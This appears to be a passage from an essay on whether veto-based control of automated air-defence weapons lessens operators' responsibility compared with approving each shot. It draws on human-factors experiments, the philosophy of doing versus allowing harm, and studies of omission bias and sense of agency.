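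This is the opposite of what the claim about vetoes predicts, but it is weak evidence. The veto group had a fixed interval in which to respond, so the groups worked under different time pressure, and practice also had strong effects. The veto group may have checked more because its aid freed people from carrying out the repairs by hand, which the other group still had to do, and so gave them more time to look at the readings. The study also compared a veto with a recommendation rather than with a request for approval.

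*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) studied a task closer to weapon control, and its results favour the veto less. Twelve people, three at each of four levels of automation, each supervised four simulated armed drones during two half-hour missions. At the three lower levels, participants armed and fired every weapon by hand, with different amounts of help in planning. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired by exception, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action so that the participant could veto it.

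The drones in the exception group spent the least time waiting for human attention. When orders changed often, the group's overall performance was significantly better than that of only the worst of the other three groups, whose computer predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. The exception group's drones also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. Revised orders sometimes told participants to spare a target. If participants overlooked such an order, the computer in exception mode would carry on with the old plan, whereas those firing by hand still had to press the button to do any harm.

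With only three people at each level, one careless participant could have made much of the difference. None of the groups worked by consent, so the experiment compares a veto with manual firing. It also shows why premise 1 can fail even for a weapon that fires by default. Participants in the exception group contributed only silence to the final step, but they also planned routes and reassigned targets, which determined where each drone would be when the computer fired.

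Mitchell and colleagues also counted attacks on friendly targets as errors of commission, which they define as taking a wrong action. In exception mode, however, the participant's mistake was failing to act. Their classification therefore obscures the distinction between acting wrongly and failing to act, on which the claim about vetoes depends.

A better test would compare management by consent directly with management by exception. It would also vary how often the machine is right, because the downside of strict approval in the worked example depends on that. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, varied both in a study of people supervising several simulated drones.

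### Too early or too late

An operator who doubts a track must still decide when to use the veto. Dekker and Woods's air traffic control experiment shows how hard this can be, even for experts. They gathered four working controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher around a still picture of a future radar display. In the scenario, pilots chose their own routes, and two streams of traffic were about to cross. One aircraft had just reported that it was starting to climb when its radio and altitude reporting failed, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would go.

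One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once and space them five miles apart. The others protested that this would cause "a mad scramble" and might waste half the airspace. They then considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but this would have swamped the controller with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft would have put controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same space, which they thought could make matters worse. Eventually one of them asked, "do we have to do anything?" The group never agreed on how to intervene and left the matter to the pilots.

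Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. If controllers intervene early, they don't know which aircraft are in danger, so they must restrict many of them on little evidence. If they wait, they get better evidence but run out of time to use it. Dekker and Woods doubt that training can remove the problem. Their study was exploratory, with six participants and no time limit, so it cannot show how often controllers would get the timing wrong. A time limit would probably have made late intervention even harder.

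The operator faces the same dilemma during a ten-second veto window. Two seconds in, the operator may know little beyond the software's label, and vetoing on a hunch could let a missile through. By the ninth second, the object may have turned away or answered a radio call, but the operator has only one second left to understand this and press the button. Approval has a similar problem, because a hasty approval may kill a friendly crew and a late one may fail to stop the missile. If the operator remains undecided, however, the weapon fires under veto but not under approval.

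Software could flag doubtful tracks for the operator, but Dekker and Woods found this unpromising in air traffic control, because an alarm set to go off at a threshold typically comes too early to mean much or too late to be useful. They would rather have the machine keep the human informed about how much difficulty it is having. In a weapon, this might mean showing that a classification had become less certain over the past few seconds. Neither method would catch a friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled with high confidence from the start.

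Experience may not teach operators when to intervene. Dekker and Woods observe that an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary, because the collision it was meant to prevent never happens. Feedback on vetoes is more lopsided. An operator who vetoes a shot at a real missile soon learns of the mistake from the explosion, but one who lets the weapon destroy a friendly aircraft may take much longer to find out, because the track vanishes from the display just as a missile's would. An operator who learned only from the display could come to use the veto too seldom.

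Pressing the right control at the right moment also does no good if the machine keeps going. Olson describes the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994, which killed 264 people. The copilot had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot then adjusted the tail trim to climb while the pilots pushed the other way to continue their approach. They could not work out what was opposing them, and on that version of the aircraft, pushing against the autopilot did not switch it off. A veto button is simpler than an airliner's controls, but the operator still has to know what it stops, such as whether it cancels one launch or the whole engagement.

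### When there is no time to approve each shot

In a saturation attack, an enemy launches too many missiles at once for the defenders to approve firing at each one individually. Suppose 20 missiles will arrive within a minute and one operator needs ten seconds to check each track, which is enough time to check six. Under strict approval, the other 14 get through without the battery firing at them, whereas under veto it fires at all 14.

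Reflex approval would avoid those missed threats, but it takes time away from checking. If each unexamined approval takes one second, the operator can properly check only four tracks, because four checks and 16 quick approvals take 56 seconds. With a veto, the operator would have time to check six. Under these conditions, requiring a button press for every shot reduces human scrutiny, the opposite of what one would expect from the moral-buffer argument.

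The software's error rate may further strengthen the case against strict approval. During a heavy raid, nearly all the tracks it recommends for engagement may be real missiles. If only one in a hundred is a mistake, strict approval misses 99 real threats for every wrong shot it avoids. Few commanders would accept that ratio, and it would be hard to justify to a ship's crew.

Bainbridge reached a similar view about industrial processes that can fail within seconds. She wrote that when there is no warning and no time for a person to work out what is happening, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. She added that if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Defenders are in a harder position than plant designers because an enemy decides whether they are attacked. They can still ask whether the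 software is reliable enough to trust with the response.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate both sides of the argument with an officer who coordinates a ship's air defence. An officer with too many tracks to handle may send orders to friendly aircraft too late to save the ship. But the same overload could stop the officer from calling off a weapon aimed at an airliner. In the example of the 20 missiles, the operator never looks at 14 of the tracks on which the weapon fires. The case for a veto in a saturation attack is therefore mostly a case for automatic fire, since the operator can veto only a few of the shots.

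The pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey would probably find it hard to choose between approval and veto for an air-defense battery. Severe time pressure and a heavy workload made them more willing to accept management by exception, but so did low criticality, and few tasks are more critical than deciding whether to shoot down an aircraft. Their answers also suggest that the choice should change with the circumstances. A battery left in veto mode after a raid may face few missiles and many friendly aircraft. If half of its recommendations are then mistakes, strict approval fails to engage only one real threat for each wrong shot it prevents.

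## Whether leaving a veto unused is an act or an omission

Premise 2 is that people feel less responsible for what they let happen than for what they do. It can explain a difference between veto and approval only if leaving a veto unused counts as letting harm happen. In the worked example, the operator leaves the veto unused 97 times, and probably not all of these count as letting harm happen.

### Three kinds of silence

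Suppose again that the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile and gives the operator ten seconds to veto the attack. The operator does not veto it, and the weapon fires. There are at least three possible reasons for not using the veto.

The operator may have assented. In that case, they compared the object's speed, height and course with the label, decided that it was a missile, and took their hand away from the button. They made a decision about this track and carried it out by not pressing the button. If the display gave no sign of the mistake, they could not have discovered it in the time they had.

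The operator may instead have deferred to the machine. They saw the alert but didn't check the track, because the software was usually right or because they thought identification should be left to it. They decided to rely on the software without making any decision about the aircraft. If a glance at the speed reading would have ruled out a missile, they could have discovered the mistake.

An operator may also leave a veto unused because they missed the alert, in which case they made no decision. Whether they could have known about the track depends on why they missed it. They could have if they were reading a magazine, but not if they were busy with a real missile. If they had been staring at a quiet display for two hours, Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention suggests that the fault lies partly with whoever set the length of the watch.

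An operator who is still checking the track when the time runs out fits none of these descriptions exactly. They have neither deferred to the software nor agreed to the shot.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, illustrates the idea with a rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital and sees a third man in the path of a rolling boulder. If the worker stops to help him, the other two will die. Most people think the worker may drive on. But if the boulder were blocking the road, and the worker could reach the hospital in time only by pushing it onto the third man, most people think the worker may not do so. One man dies and two survive in both cases, but the worker allows the death in the first case and causes it in the second.

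Checking whether the operator pressed a button cannot settle whether the operator did harm or only allowed it, because a person may be able to do harm by keeping still and allow harm by acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example of each, though philosophers dispute both. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance and so does harm through inaction. A benefactor who telephones a lawyer to cancel a payment lets a child starve and so allows harm through an action.

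The encyclopedia also separates the distinction between doing and allowing harm from others that people confuse with it, including whether someone intended the harm and whether they could easily have prevented it. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has still killed them. Likewise, an operator who approves a shot at a friendly aircraft, meaning to destroy a missile, has killed the aircraft's crew.

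### Quinn's train

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), the philosopher Warren Quinn devised a case that is close to an unused veto. Someone is aboard a train that is hurrying to save several people from death. The train is on automatic control, so nobody has to do anything to keep it moving. The person sees a man trapped on the track ahead and could brake, but stopping would mean abandoning the rescue. The person does not brake, and the train kills the man.

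Quinn holds that the person aboard the train killed the man and did not merely allow him to die. In Quinn's view, people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, and they allow harm when their most direct contribution is a failure to prevent it. The action may be that of an object, in this case the train, which kills the man after the person leaves the brakes off because they want it to keep going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the train acts as the person's agent, taking them where they want to go. If they had left the brakes off for some other reason, and would not have minded somebody else stopping the train, they would not have killed the man.

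Quinn's judgment depends heavily on this reason, as his companion case shows. After an explosion on a train, someone sets the controls to run forward automatically and hurries back to treat five badly wounded passengers. They then learn that a man is trapped on the track far ahead. If they stay with the wounded, the train will kill him. Quinn counts staying as allowing the death, because the person stays to treat the passengers, not to keep the train moving.

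An operator who assents to a shot is like the person in the first case. They want the weapon to fire at the track, and would object if a colleague vetoed the shot. The launch serves their purpose just as the train's movement serves the rescuer's. On Quinn's account, this operator does harm in the same sense as one who presses "approve". The operator's mistake about the target doesn't change this, because the rescuer doesn't want to crush anybody either.

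An operator who was not watching, by contrast, had no purpose that this launch served and would not have minded a veto. Their most direct contribution was a failure to stop the weapon, so they allowed the deaths. The operator who deferred to the software is harder to classify. They may want the weapon to destroy whatever the software labels as hostile, which would make them more like the rescuer. But if they would not have minded a colleague's veto, they are closer to the operator who wasn't watching.

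These verdicts do not match the amount of blame each operator deserves. An operator who was reading a magazine only allowed a friendly crew to die, yet may deserve far more blame than one who killed the crew but has the good excuse of having checked the track as well as anyone could in ten seconds. Quinn himself separates blame from the strength of the right that someone violates. In his example, the police need less justification to enter a home than a private citizen does, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad. An operator therefore can't escape blame just by showing that they allowed a wrongful shot rather than fired it.

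James Rachels made the more radical argument in 1975 that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath. Another means to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Rachels thought the two men equally bad. Scott Hill objected in 2018 that the men did not have the same options, because only the second could choose between killing and letting die. Hill imagines a third man who finds the boy drowning and chooses to kill him anyway. This man seems worse than either of the other two.

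An objection like Hill's arises at the console, because some veto systems might also have a button that fires at once, without waiting for the countdown. An operator who presses it with six seconds left lets the weapon proceed and also removes six seconds in which someone might have noticed the mistake. A comparison between approval and veto would need to exclude such a button, because it gives the veto operator a choice that the approving operator lacks.

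### Objections and two rival accounts

Quinn's critics complain that he does not explain the difference between an action and an inaction. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* reports that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asked why failing to help should not count as an action, and adds that pushing the boulder could equally count as not leaving it where it was. Ordinary intuition is enough to tell action from inaction in the rescue cases. It helps less at a console, where "the operator let the countdown run" and "the operator did not press the button" describe the same ten seconds.

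Quinn's account also has the awkward result that an operator who stops wanting the shots and becomes indifferent to them moves from doing harm to allowing it, even though they behave the same way and the same aircraft are shot down. The indifference that Cummings fears a moral buffer will produce would thus put the operator's conduct in the category that is supposed to be easier to justify. Quinn could answer that indifference to other people's lives is itself blameworthy, but then the blame would come from the attitude, and the distinction between doing and allowing would contribute little.

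Philippa Foot, whose work began the modern debate, avoids this difficulty by ignoring the person's wishes and asking how the person is related to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence, or if they keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or if they remove an obstacle that was holding it back. If the software started the engagement and the weapon would have fired anyway, an operator who leaves the veto unused has failed to stop a sequence, whatever they wanted. All three silences are then cases of allowing harm.

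However, Foot's account could imply that an operator who presses a button to launch a missile only allows the harm, a description few people would accept. If the software has already chosen a target and a launcher, the missing approval could count as an obstacle to the sequence, which the operator removes by pressing "approve".

Jeff McMahan's examples suggest one solution. He thinks that a firefighter who sets up a net for someone who has jumped from a burning building, then moves it to catch two other people, allows the first person to die, whereas an enemy of the jumper who takes the net away kills. It therefore matters who provided the protection, as well as who removed it. The army requires approval to protect aircraft that its software may have mislabelled, and an operator has no right to remove that protection at will. Foot's account needs similar additions in other respects too. Woollard's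 *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* defends a version on which people bring about an outcome only if their behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it, but concedes that philosophers still need to explain what makes something part of a sequence.

Bennett's own test is simpler. Bennett compares someone who pushes a vehicle down a slope towards a cliff with someone who could put a rock in front of a vehicle that is already rolling, but doesn't. Most of the ways the first person could have moved would have left the vehicle where it was, while most of the ways the second could have moved would have let it go over the cliff. On this test, an operator who approves a shot does harm, because scratching their head, picking up the phone or pressing any other button would have left the missile on its launcher. An operator who leaves a veto unused allows harm, because all of those movements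 would have let the weapon fire.

Of the three accounts, Bennett's test matches the default action most closely, but it has a known weakness. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin who shoots his victim while a second assassin waits across the street, ready to shoot if the first hesitates. Most of what the first assassin could have done would have ended in the same death, so Bennett's test implies that he merely allowed it. Similarly, if a second battery were set to fire whenever the first held back, the test would imply that an operator who pressed "approve" at the first battery merely allowed the deaths.

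| What the operator does | Quinn | Foot | Bennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses "approve" | Doing | Doing, if the press starts the sequence | Doing |
| Assents in silence | Doing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Defers to the software | Depends on whether they want the shot | Allowing | Allowing |
| Fails to attend | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |

The table assumes that somebody else switched the weapon on and that no second battery stands ready to fire.

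The three philosophers also disagree about whether the line between doing and allowing harm matters morally. Quinn and Foot think doing harm needs more justification than allowing it, because people have stronger rights against interference than they have to help. Bennett thinks his distinction has no moral weight of its own, and that killing seems worse because people can usually avoid killing more easily than they can prevent a death. His explanation suits a veto well. An operator who has to approve an attack can avoid harm by doing nearly anything else, whereas one with a veto has to find the mistake and press a button within ten seconds.

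If Bennett is right, people's leniency toward a silent operator should shrink as the veto becomes easier to use. An operator who knew within one second that the track was friendly, and had a finger on the veto button, could have prevented the deaths almost as easily as an approving operator could have avoided causing them. Bennett also warns against treating "I could have prevented it, but I did not" as similar to having nothing to do with the event.

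Philosophical argument can't show whether operators have the feeling that premise 2 describes, but it can help to show whether the feeling would be a mistake. If Foot is right, an operator who feels less answerable for a shot they allowed may be responding to a real moral difference, though probably a small one, because the army put the operator there to stop wrong shots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who fail to feed their children, whose conduct is appalling although they only allow the harm. If Quinn is right, an operator who checks a track and silently accepts it is as answerable as one who approves it, and the feeling would be an illusion produced by the default.

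### Responsibility at switch-on

*The Start Button Problem* argues that responsibility begins when someone switches the weapon on. That argument applies here too, because switching it on was an action, whatever the operator later failed to do. The paper supports the argument with the example of a car factory that needs a person only to press a button at the start of each production cycle. In one version, the robots find that a part is missing, improvise a replacement from other parts, and build a car that nobody designed. According to the paper, the robots have not decided anything, because they have only run a program that let them adapt. It places "the last relevant will" behind the result in the decision to start the factory.

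That phrase fits an unattended factory better than a weapon with a working veto. In the paper's example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon, no one is standing by to veto the shot. But if an operator has ten seconds to stop it, the last relevant will may be the operator's. The paper is also unclear about how much responsibility the person at the start carries. It first says that it may be too much to blame them entirely for an unforeseeable result, then concludes that they assume full responsibility for the system's output.

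Proposals for making the decision at switch-on more careful offer a better reason to put responsibility there. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directives that patients use to say what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, commanders would use the directive to settle what it may do. They would prepare by working with the weapon in development, training and simulation, where engineers can slow down a fast engagement so that people can think through each decision.

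Deciding in advance would let people think carefully while they still have time. Devitt argues this because practice can speed up a trained reaction, but not deliberate reasoning. A commander could spend a week deciding how a battery should treat an unidentified aircraft in a civilian corridor, whereas the veto operator has ten seconds. On this view, it matters less whether the operator's silence is an act, because the decision that deserves scrutiny was made earlier.

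The medical comparison fails in two ways. A patient who signs a directive accepts a risk to themselves, while a commander who signs one mostly imposes risks on other people. A doctor can also read the patient's directive at the bedside and see that it doesn't anticipate what has happened, but a weapon applies its instructions to a friendly aircraft without any such check. Devitt proposes a method but does not set the limits that a particular directive would need.

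In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control over a weapon even when nobody can intervene after launch. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. In his view, a weapon extends the will of the people who deploy it if they understand it well enough to foresee what it will do and limit its targets, area and time of operation accordingly.

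One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user would keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night when no one is likely to be driving a bulldozer. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood considers the weapon to have been under the user's control, because the user knew of the risk and accepted it. He compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemy troops are firing from, knowing that civilians may also be inside.

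Wood contrasts such weapons with systems to which people offload their will. His main example is software that recommends targets to a human analyst. Wood argues that an analyst who simply defers to the recommendation stops acting as an agent, even though they make the final choice. A commander who deploys an unattended weapon within tight limits, however, may have extended their will. We can therefore infer little about control from the usual ranking of approval above veto.

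Wood's distinction also separates the three ways an operator can leave a veto unused. An operator who checks a track and assents to the shot uses the weapon to extend their own will. One who defers has offloaded that will, and one who isn't watching has exercised no will over the shot. In the last two cases, the weapon may still extend the will of the commander who chose the mode and set the rules. That is a reason to hold the commander responsible, but it doesn't show whether the operator did their own job.

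### What the person at the switch cannot foresee

When a commander turns on a battery, they can be responsible only for what they can foresee. If they know that one in ten of its recommendations is wrong, they can expect about ten wrong shots in every hundred when nobody vetoes any, but they can't know which aircraft those will be. They have accepted a risk, much as Wood's grenade thrower has, and can ask whether the threat justifies it. The operator with the veto, unlike the commander, may be able to learn something about the particular aircraft.

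Unknown faults are harder to deal with. Suppose engineers tested the software against missiles and aircraft in clear conditions, and nobody discovered that interference between two radars creates false tracks. The commander could foresee that the software would sometimes be wrong, as all software is, but not this fault or the need to keep the radars apart. Wood's test gives the commander some protection, since it requires that they could reasonably foresee what the weapon would do. Devitt likewise makes foreseeable consequences a condition of responsibility. If foreseeing that the software might somehow go wrong were enough, commanders would be equally responsible for faults they could have avoided and faults nobody could have found.

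*The Start Button Problem* requires no more foresight than that, but it concedes that responsibility becomes hard to classify when effects appear months or years after someone starts a system, because the usual ideas of intent, fault and causation no longer fit easily. A battery may raise the same problem within a day. A commander who turns on automatic mode at dawn may be asleep when the battery fires at noon, and the situation in the air may be nothing like the one they planned for.

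By noon a different operator may also be at the console. Suppose the commander reasonably chose automatic mode because a missile raid had begun. The raid ends, friendly aircraft return, and the next operator leaves the mode unchanged without thinking about it. The failure came after the switch-on, which was justified. Now suppose the commander orders automatic mode against the operator's advice, when the sky is full of friendly aircraft, and the operator misses one false track out of thirty. Most of the responsibility seems to lie with the commander, who created a task that few operators could perform. The person who gives an order may not even regard it as switching on the weapon, as happened with an order to bring launchers to ready in one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

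In both examples, each person's share of responsibility depends on what they could know and change, and one person's share need not reduce the other's. Schieman makes this point about human soldiers in *The Soldier's Share*. He discusses the murder of an Iraqi family by American soldiers, one of whom had told a psychiatrist and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that this soldier is fully guilty and that his superiors were still to blame for leaving him on duty. He extends the argument to autonomous weapons by treating them as tools, so responsibility falls on the people who use them, especially commanders, who must be competent to recognise a weapon's limits.

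The comparison is limited, because a soldier who commits murder forms an intention and software does not. But it shows that the operator's omission still matters even if switching the system on was an action. A commander may be fully to blame for deploying a battery known to mislabel aircraft, and an operator may also be fully to blame for ignoring an obvious false track. The argument from switch-on makes premise 2 less important in assigning responsibility, though it doesn't settle what the operator will feel.

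### How people judge omissions

Psychologists have mostly used written stories to study how people judge harm. Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron (1991), in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, described a tennis player who wants to beat a stronger opponent and knows that the opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, the player recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In the other, the opponent chooses the dressing himself and the player says nothing. The player has the same motive and the opponent falls ill either way, but participants often rated the recommendation as more immoral than the silence.

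In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) reported a similar pattern in decisions. They asked people about vaccinating a child against a sometimes fatal disease with a vaccine that could itself kill. Many were reluctant to vaccinate even when the vaccine was much less likely to kill the child than the disease was. They seemed to prefer allowing a larger risk to creating a smaller one.

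In these stories, doing nothing usually leaves things as they are, whereas under a veto it leads to a missile launch. People might treat vetoing as the cautious choice because it preserves the status quo. In *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, Ritov and Baron (1992) separated the preference for inaction from the preference for the status quo by describing situations that would change unless someone acted. People still tended to favour inaction, which suggests that omission bias could apply to a veto even though the default is to fire.

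Spranca and his co-authors also identified three features of omissions that make people more lenient. The person who omits to act usually doesn't move, the harm usually has another obvious cause, and the harm would have happened even if the person had been absent or ignorant. An unused veto has all three features, because the operator doesn't move, the software is an obvious alternative cause, and the weapon would have fired even if the operator had been absent. The second feature also connects premise 2 to premise 3, because people who credit the machine with the decision have found another cause for the harm.

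*Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the tennis study with 313 participants, giving the different endings to separate groups. Those who read about the recommendation judged the player more immoral and more responsible than those who read about the silence. The difference in responsibility was between 0.40 and 0.53 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. But participants rated regret slightly higher for the silence. If a veto operator's own feelings resembled regret more than blame, staying silent might weigh on them more than pressing a button would.

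The best overall estimate comes from a meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*. It combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found that people judged harmful acts more harshly than omissions by an average of 0.45 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen person judging an act would give a harsher rating than one judging an omission about 62 per cent of the time. That figure would be 50 per cent if there were no effect, and about 54 and 71 per cent at the ends of the confidence interval.

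This is modest support for premise 2, and the average probably overstates the effect for operators. Yeung and colleagues found larger effects for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. They also found some signs of publication bias, although an effect remained after most of their corrections for it. There was tentative evidence that the size of the effect depends on whether people judge themselves or someone else, and on whether the person had a responsibility to act. The tennis player has no special duty to look after his opponent's diet, but a veto operator's job is to stop wrong shots, and people may judge a failure to do that job almost as harshly as a harmful act.

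The effect may also depend on why people think someone stayed silent. Participants in the tennis study know that the player saw the danger and wanted the harm to happen. His silence is most like that of an operator who assents, except that the player has not made an honest mistake. The study is therefore little guide to how people would judge an operator who deferred to the software or missed the alert.

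### Letting a timer do the harm

Peter DeScioli, John Christner and Robert Kurzban (2011) came closer to a veto in *The Omission Strategy*, because their participants made choices with real money. One person, the taker, could take money from another, the owner, either by actively choosing to take it or by letting a timer run out, after which the money was taken automatically. In some rounds a third person could then reduce the taker's payment as punishment.

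Takers let the timer run out more often when someone could punish them. DeScioli and his co-authors concluded that people use omissions strategically to avoid condemnation, and that calling this a bias misses its purpose. A bias would mean that the takers misjudged how bad an omission is, but they seem to have understood that others would judge them less harshly for letting the timer run out, and to have done so for that reason.

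The timer resembles a veto window in the ways that matter most for the claim, since the harm happens by default and the person knows this in advance and has limited time to prevent it. Letting the timer expire is also plainly a choice, like an operator's assent. On Quinn's account, a taker who wants the money and gets it by letting the timer expire has taken it. The punishment rounds suggest that people expect others to be more lenient than Quinn would be.

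Yet a taker gains from the harm, unlike an operator who lets a weapon hit a friendly aircraft. The taker also knows exactly what will happen, whereas the operator may be wrong about what is on the screen and has to decide whether to check. Participants in the experiment cannot defer to software or miss one threat while watching another. The sums are small, and the owner loses only part of a payment. With lives at stake, an operator might be unwilling to use a veto window as an excuse, or might want that excuse far more.

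The experiment also concerns what people expect others to think, so it bears more directly on assigned than on felt accountability. Because the researchers measured choices, the results do not show whether a taker who lets the timer run out to avoid punishment feels less guilty than one who takes the money openly.

The result suggests how fear of blame could affect the use of a veto. An operator who vetoes a shot at a real missile has acted, and anyone investigating the resulting deaths will find the veto in the log. An operator who lets the weapon fire at a friendly aircraft can blame the software. If operators respond to punishment as the takers did, a threat to punish mistakes could make them veto less often. Under management by consent, the same threat could make them approve fewer shots, because withholding approval would then be the omission. An army that punished operators as severely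 for failing to veto as for vetoing wrongly might remove this incentive, but it could also blame them for shots they had no real chance to stop.

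## Experiments on how responsible operators feel

The studies of omission bias mostly asked people to judge characters in stories. Premise 2 is about how operators feel about their own part in a shot, and premise 3 is about whether they attribute the shot to the machine, so testing either one requires watching people work with machines. Psychologists and engineers have run several such experiments, but none of those described here compares approval with a veto while keeping everything else the same, so they test the premises only indirectly.

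### Asking people and timing them

The simplest way to find out how responsible people feel is to ask them. After a task, participants say how far they agree with a statement such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". The wording is a weakness because one participant may take "responsible" to mean that they deserve blame, and another that they pressed the last button. Other questionnaires ask only whether people caused an outcome, which is even further from asking whether they feel accountable.

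People's answers can also reflect what they have been told. In an experiment by Obhi and Hall, participants who shared a task with a computer said they had caused the outcome when the experimenters told them they had. An operator whose commander insists that the operator is responsible for every shot may repeat this on a questionnaire without feeling responsible when firing.

A less direct method uses the perception of time. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and his colleagues reported that when people deliberately do something that has a clear effect, the action and effect seem closer together in time than they are. When the movement is involuntary, the gap seems longer than it is. Haggard called the shortening intentional binding. Many psychologists treat it as a sign of the sense of agency, the experience of causing an outcome by one's own action. To measure it, experimenters usually ask participants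 to estimate the gap in milliseconds, then compare the estimates with the true figure. Participants are unlikely to adjust their answers to look responsible, because the question doesn't mention responsibility.

Binding may show that people feel they caused something, but it can't show whether they feel accountable for it. Someone can have a strong sense of having turned on a light without thinking about having to answer for it.

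The method is also hard to apply to vetoes, because it times the gap between an action and its effect. An operator who lets the weapon fire has not acted, and pressing the veto button prevents the launch, which leaves no event to time. Researchers could instead ask an operator who doesn't veto to estimate the gap between the end of the countdown and the launch, but that would measure how the operator perceives the timing of two machine events, rather than of an action and its effect.

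### An autopilot that takes over by degrees

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both methods to study people supervising a simulated aircraft. The 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and had no particular expertise in aircraft control. In each trial, another aircraft appeared on the flight path and the software marked it with a red circle. The participant or the software then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button. After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the conflict had been resolved.

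The experimenters varied how many of these steps the computer performed. The table adds the closest of the ten levels of automation.

| Choosing the heading | Setting it | Engaging it | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | Participant | 1 |
| Computer | Participant | Participant | 4 |
| Computer | Computer | Participant | 5 |
| Computer | Computer | Computer | 7 |

In the most automated condition, the participant "merely observed", in the experimenters' words, and could not stop the manoeuvre. The conditions therefore went straight from approval to watching, without a true veto mode (level 6).

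Each participant completed nine trials at each level, estimating the delay every time. At the end of each block they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With every step up in automation, the delay seemed longer and the ratings fell, although at the shortest delay automation made no significant difference to the estimates. The longer estimates and lower ratings both suggest that people felt less in control as the computer did more.

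The final step, from approving to watching, is the hardest to interpret. Participants who engaged the heading timed the delay from their own button press, while those who only watched timed it from a green light and a sound. The same light and sound accompanied the button press in the other conditions, which reduces the problem. But the watchers were still timing the gap between two computer signals, which could have affected their estimates whether or not they felt less in control.

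The first three conditions are easier to compare because the participant pressed the same button in each. Binding weakened across these conditions too. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and setting the heading contributed to the sense of agency over the result, although both came before the button press. If this holds for weapons, an operator who identifies a track by hand and then lets the countdown run might feel more involved than one who presses "approve" on a track that the software identified. The default would then matter less than how the operator and the software divided the earlier work.

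Participants also tended to give longer time estimates at the levels where they claimed less causation, and the correlation between each person's estimates and ratings averaged −0.84. However, each correlation was based on only four points, one for each level, and two measures that both change steadily over four points will almost always correlate strongly.

The experiment gives premise 2 some support, since participants felt they had caused less when they did less. It gives little evidence of how far a veto would restore the feeling of having caused the outcome. Participants who could have cancelled the manoeuvre might have felt almost as involved as those who engaged it, or almost as detached as spectators. The stakes were also low, because the worst outcome was a "not resolved" message.

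### Giving orders to a computer

Operators can also start a process and leave the details to the machine. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, a preprint by Didion, Garaialde and Coyle dated 6 October 2026, reports two online experiments on this arrangement. They built on work by Pfister and others, in which a leader's button press prompted a follower to press a button. The leader's time estimates showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person's estimates showed binding for the final outcome.

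Didion and her co-authors replaced the follower with a computer. In their first experiment, participants pressed a key and heard a beep, then a synthetic voice named a direction and a square on the screen moved that way. In one condition they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random. In the other they chose the direction with an arrow key. The 35 participants included in the analysis underestimated the time between their key press and the beep, and overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to these estimates.

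The second experiment removed the beep and gave the movement a purpose. Participants now directed a ghost that won or lost ten points depending on which way it went, and after every 18 trials they rated how far they had caused it to move. The researchers analysed data from 47 people. They again found binding between the key press and the computer's voice but none between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction again didn't affect the time estimates, but it did affect the ratings. People who had chosen the direction mostly said they had caused the movement, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly said they had not.

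The ratings are relevant to the argument that responsibility begins when someone switches the weapon on. The ghost moved only because participants chose to press the space bar, yet they mostly did not feel responsible for the result because the computer had picked the direction. A commander who puts a battery in automatic mode also starts a process in which the software will pick the targets. If commanders feel as these participants did, they may not feel responsible even though, according to that argument, they are. But a commander who has set limits on targets and areas has given a much more specific order than a press of the space bar, and may feel differently.

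The closest parallel to the experiments is the difference between the operator who approves a named track, which is a specific instruction, and the operator who lets a countdown run, which is no instruction. The experiments did not test that second case, so they suggest only that people more readily claim responsibility for an outcome when they have specified it.

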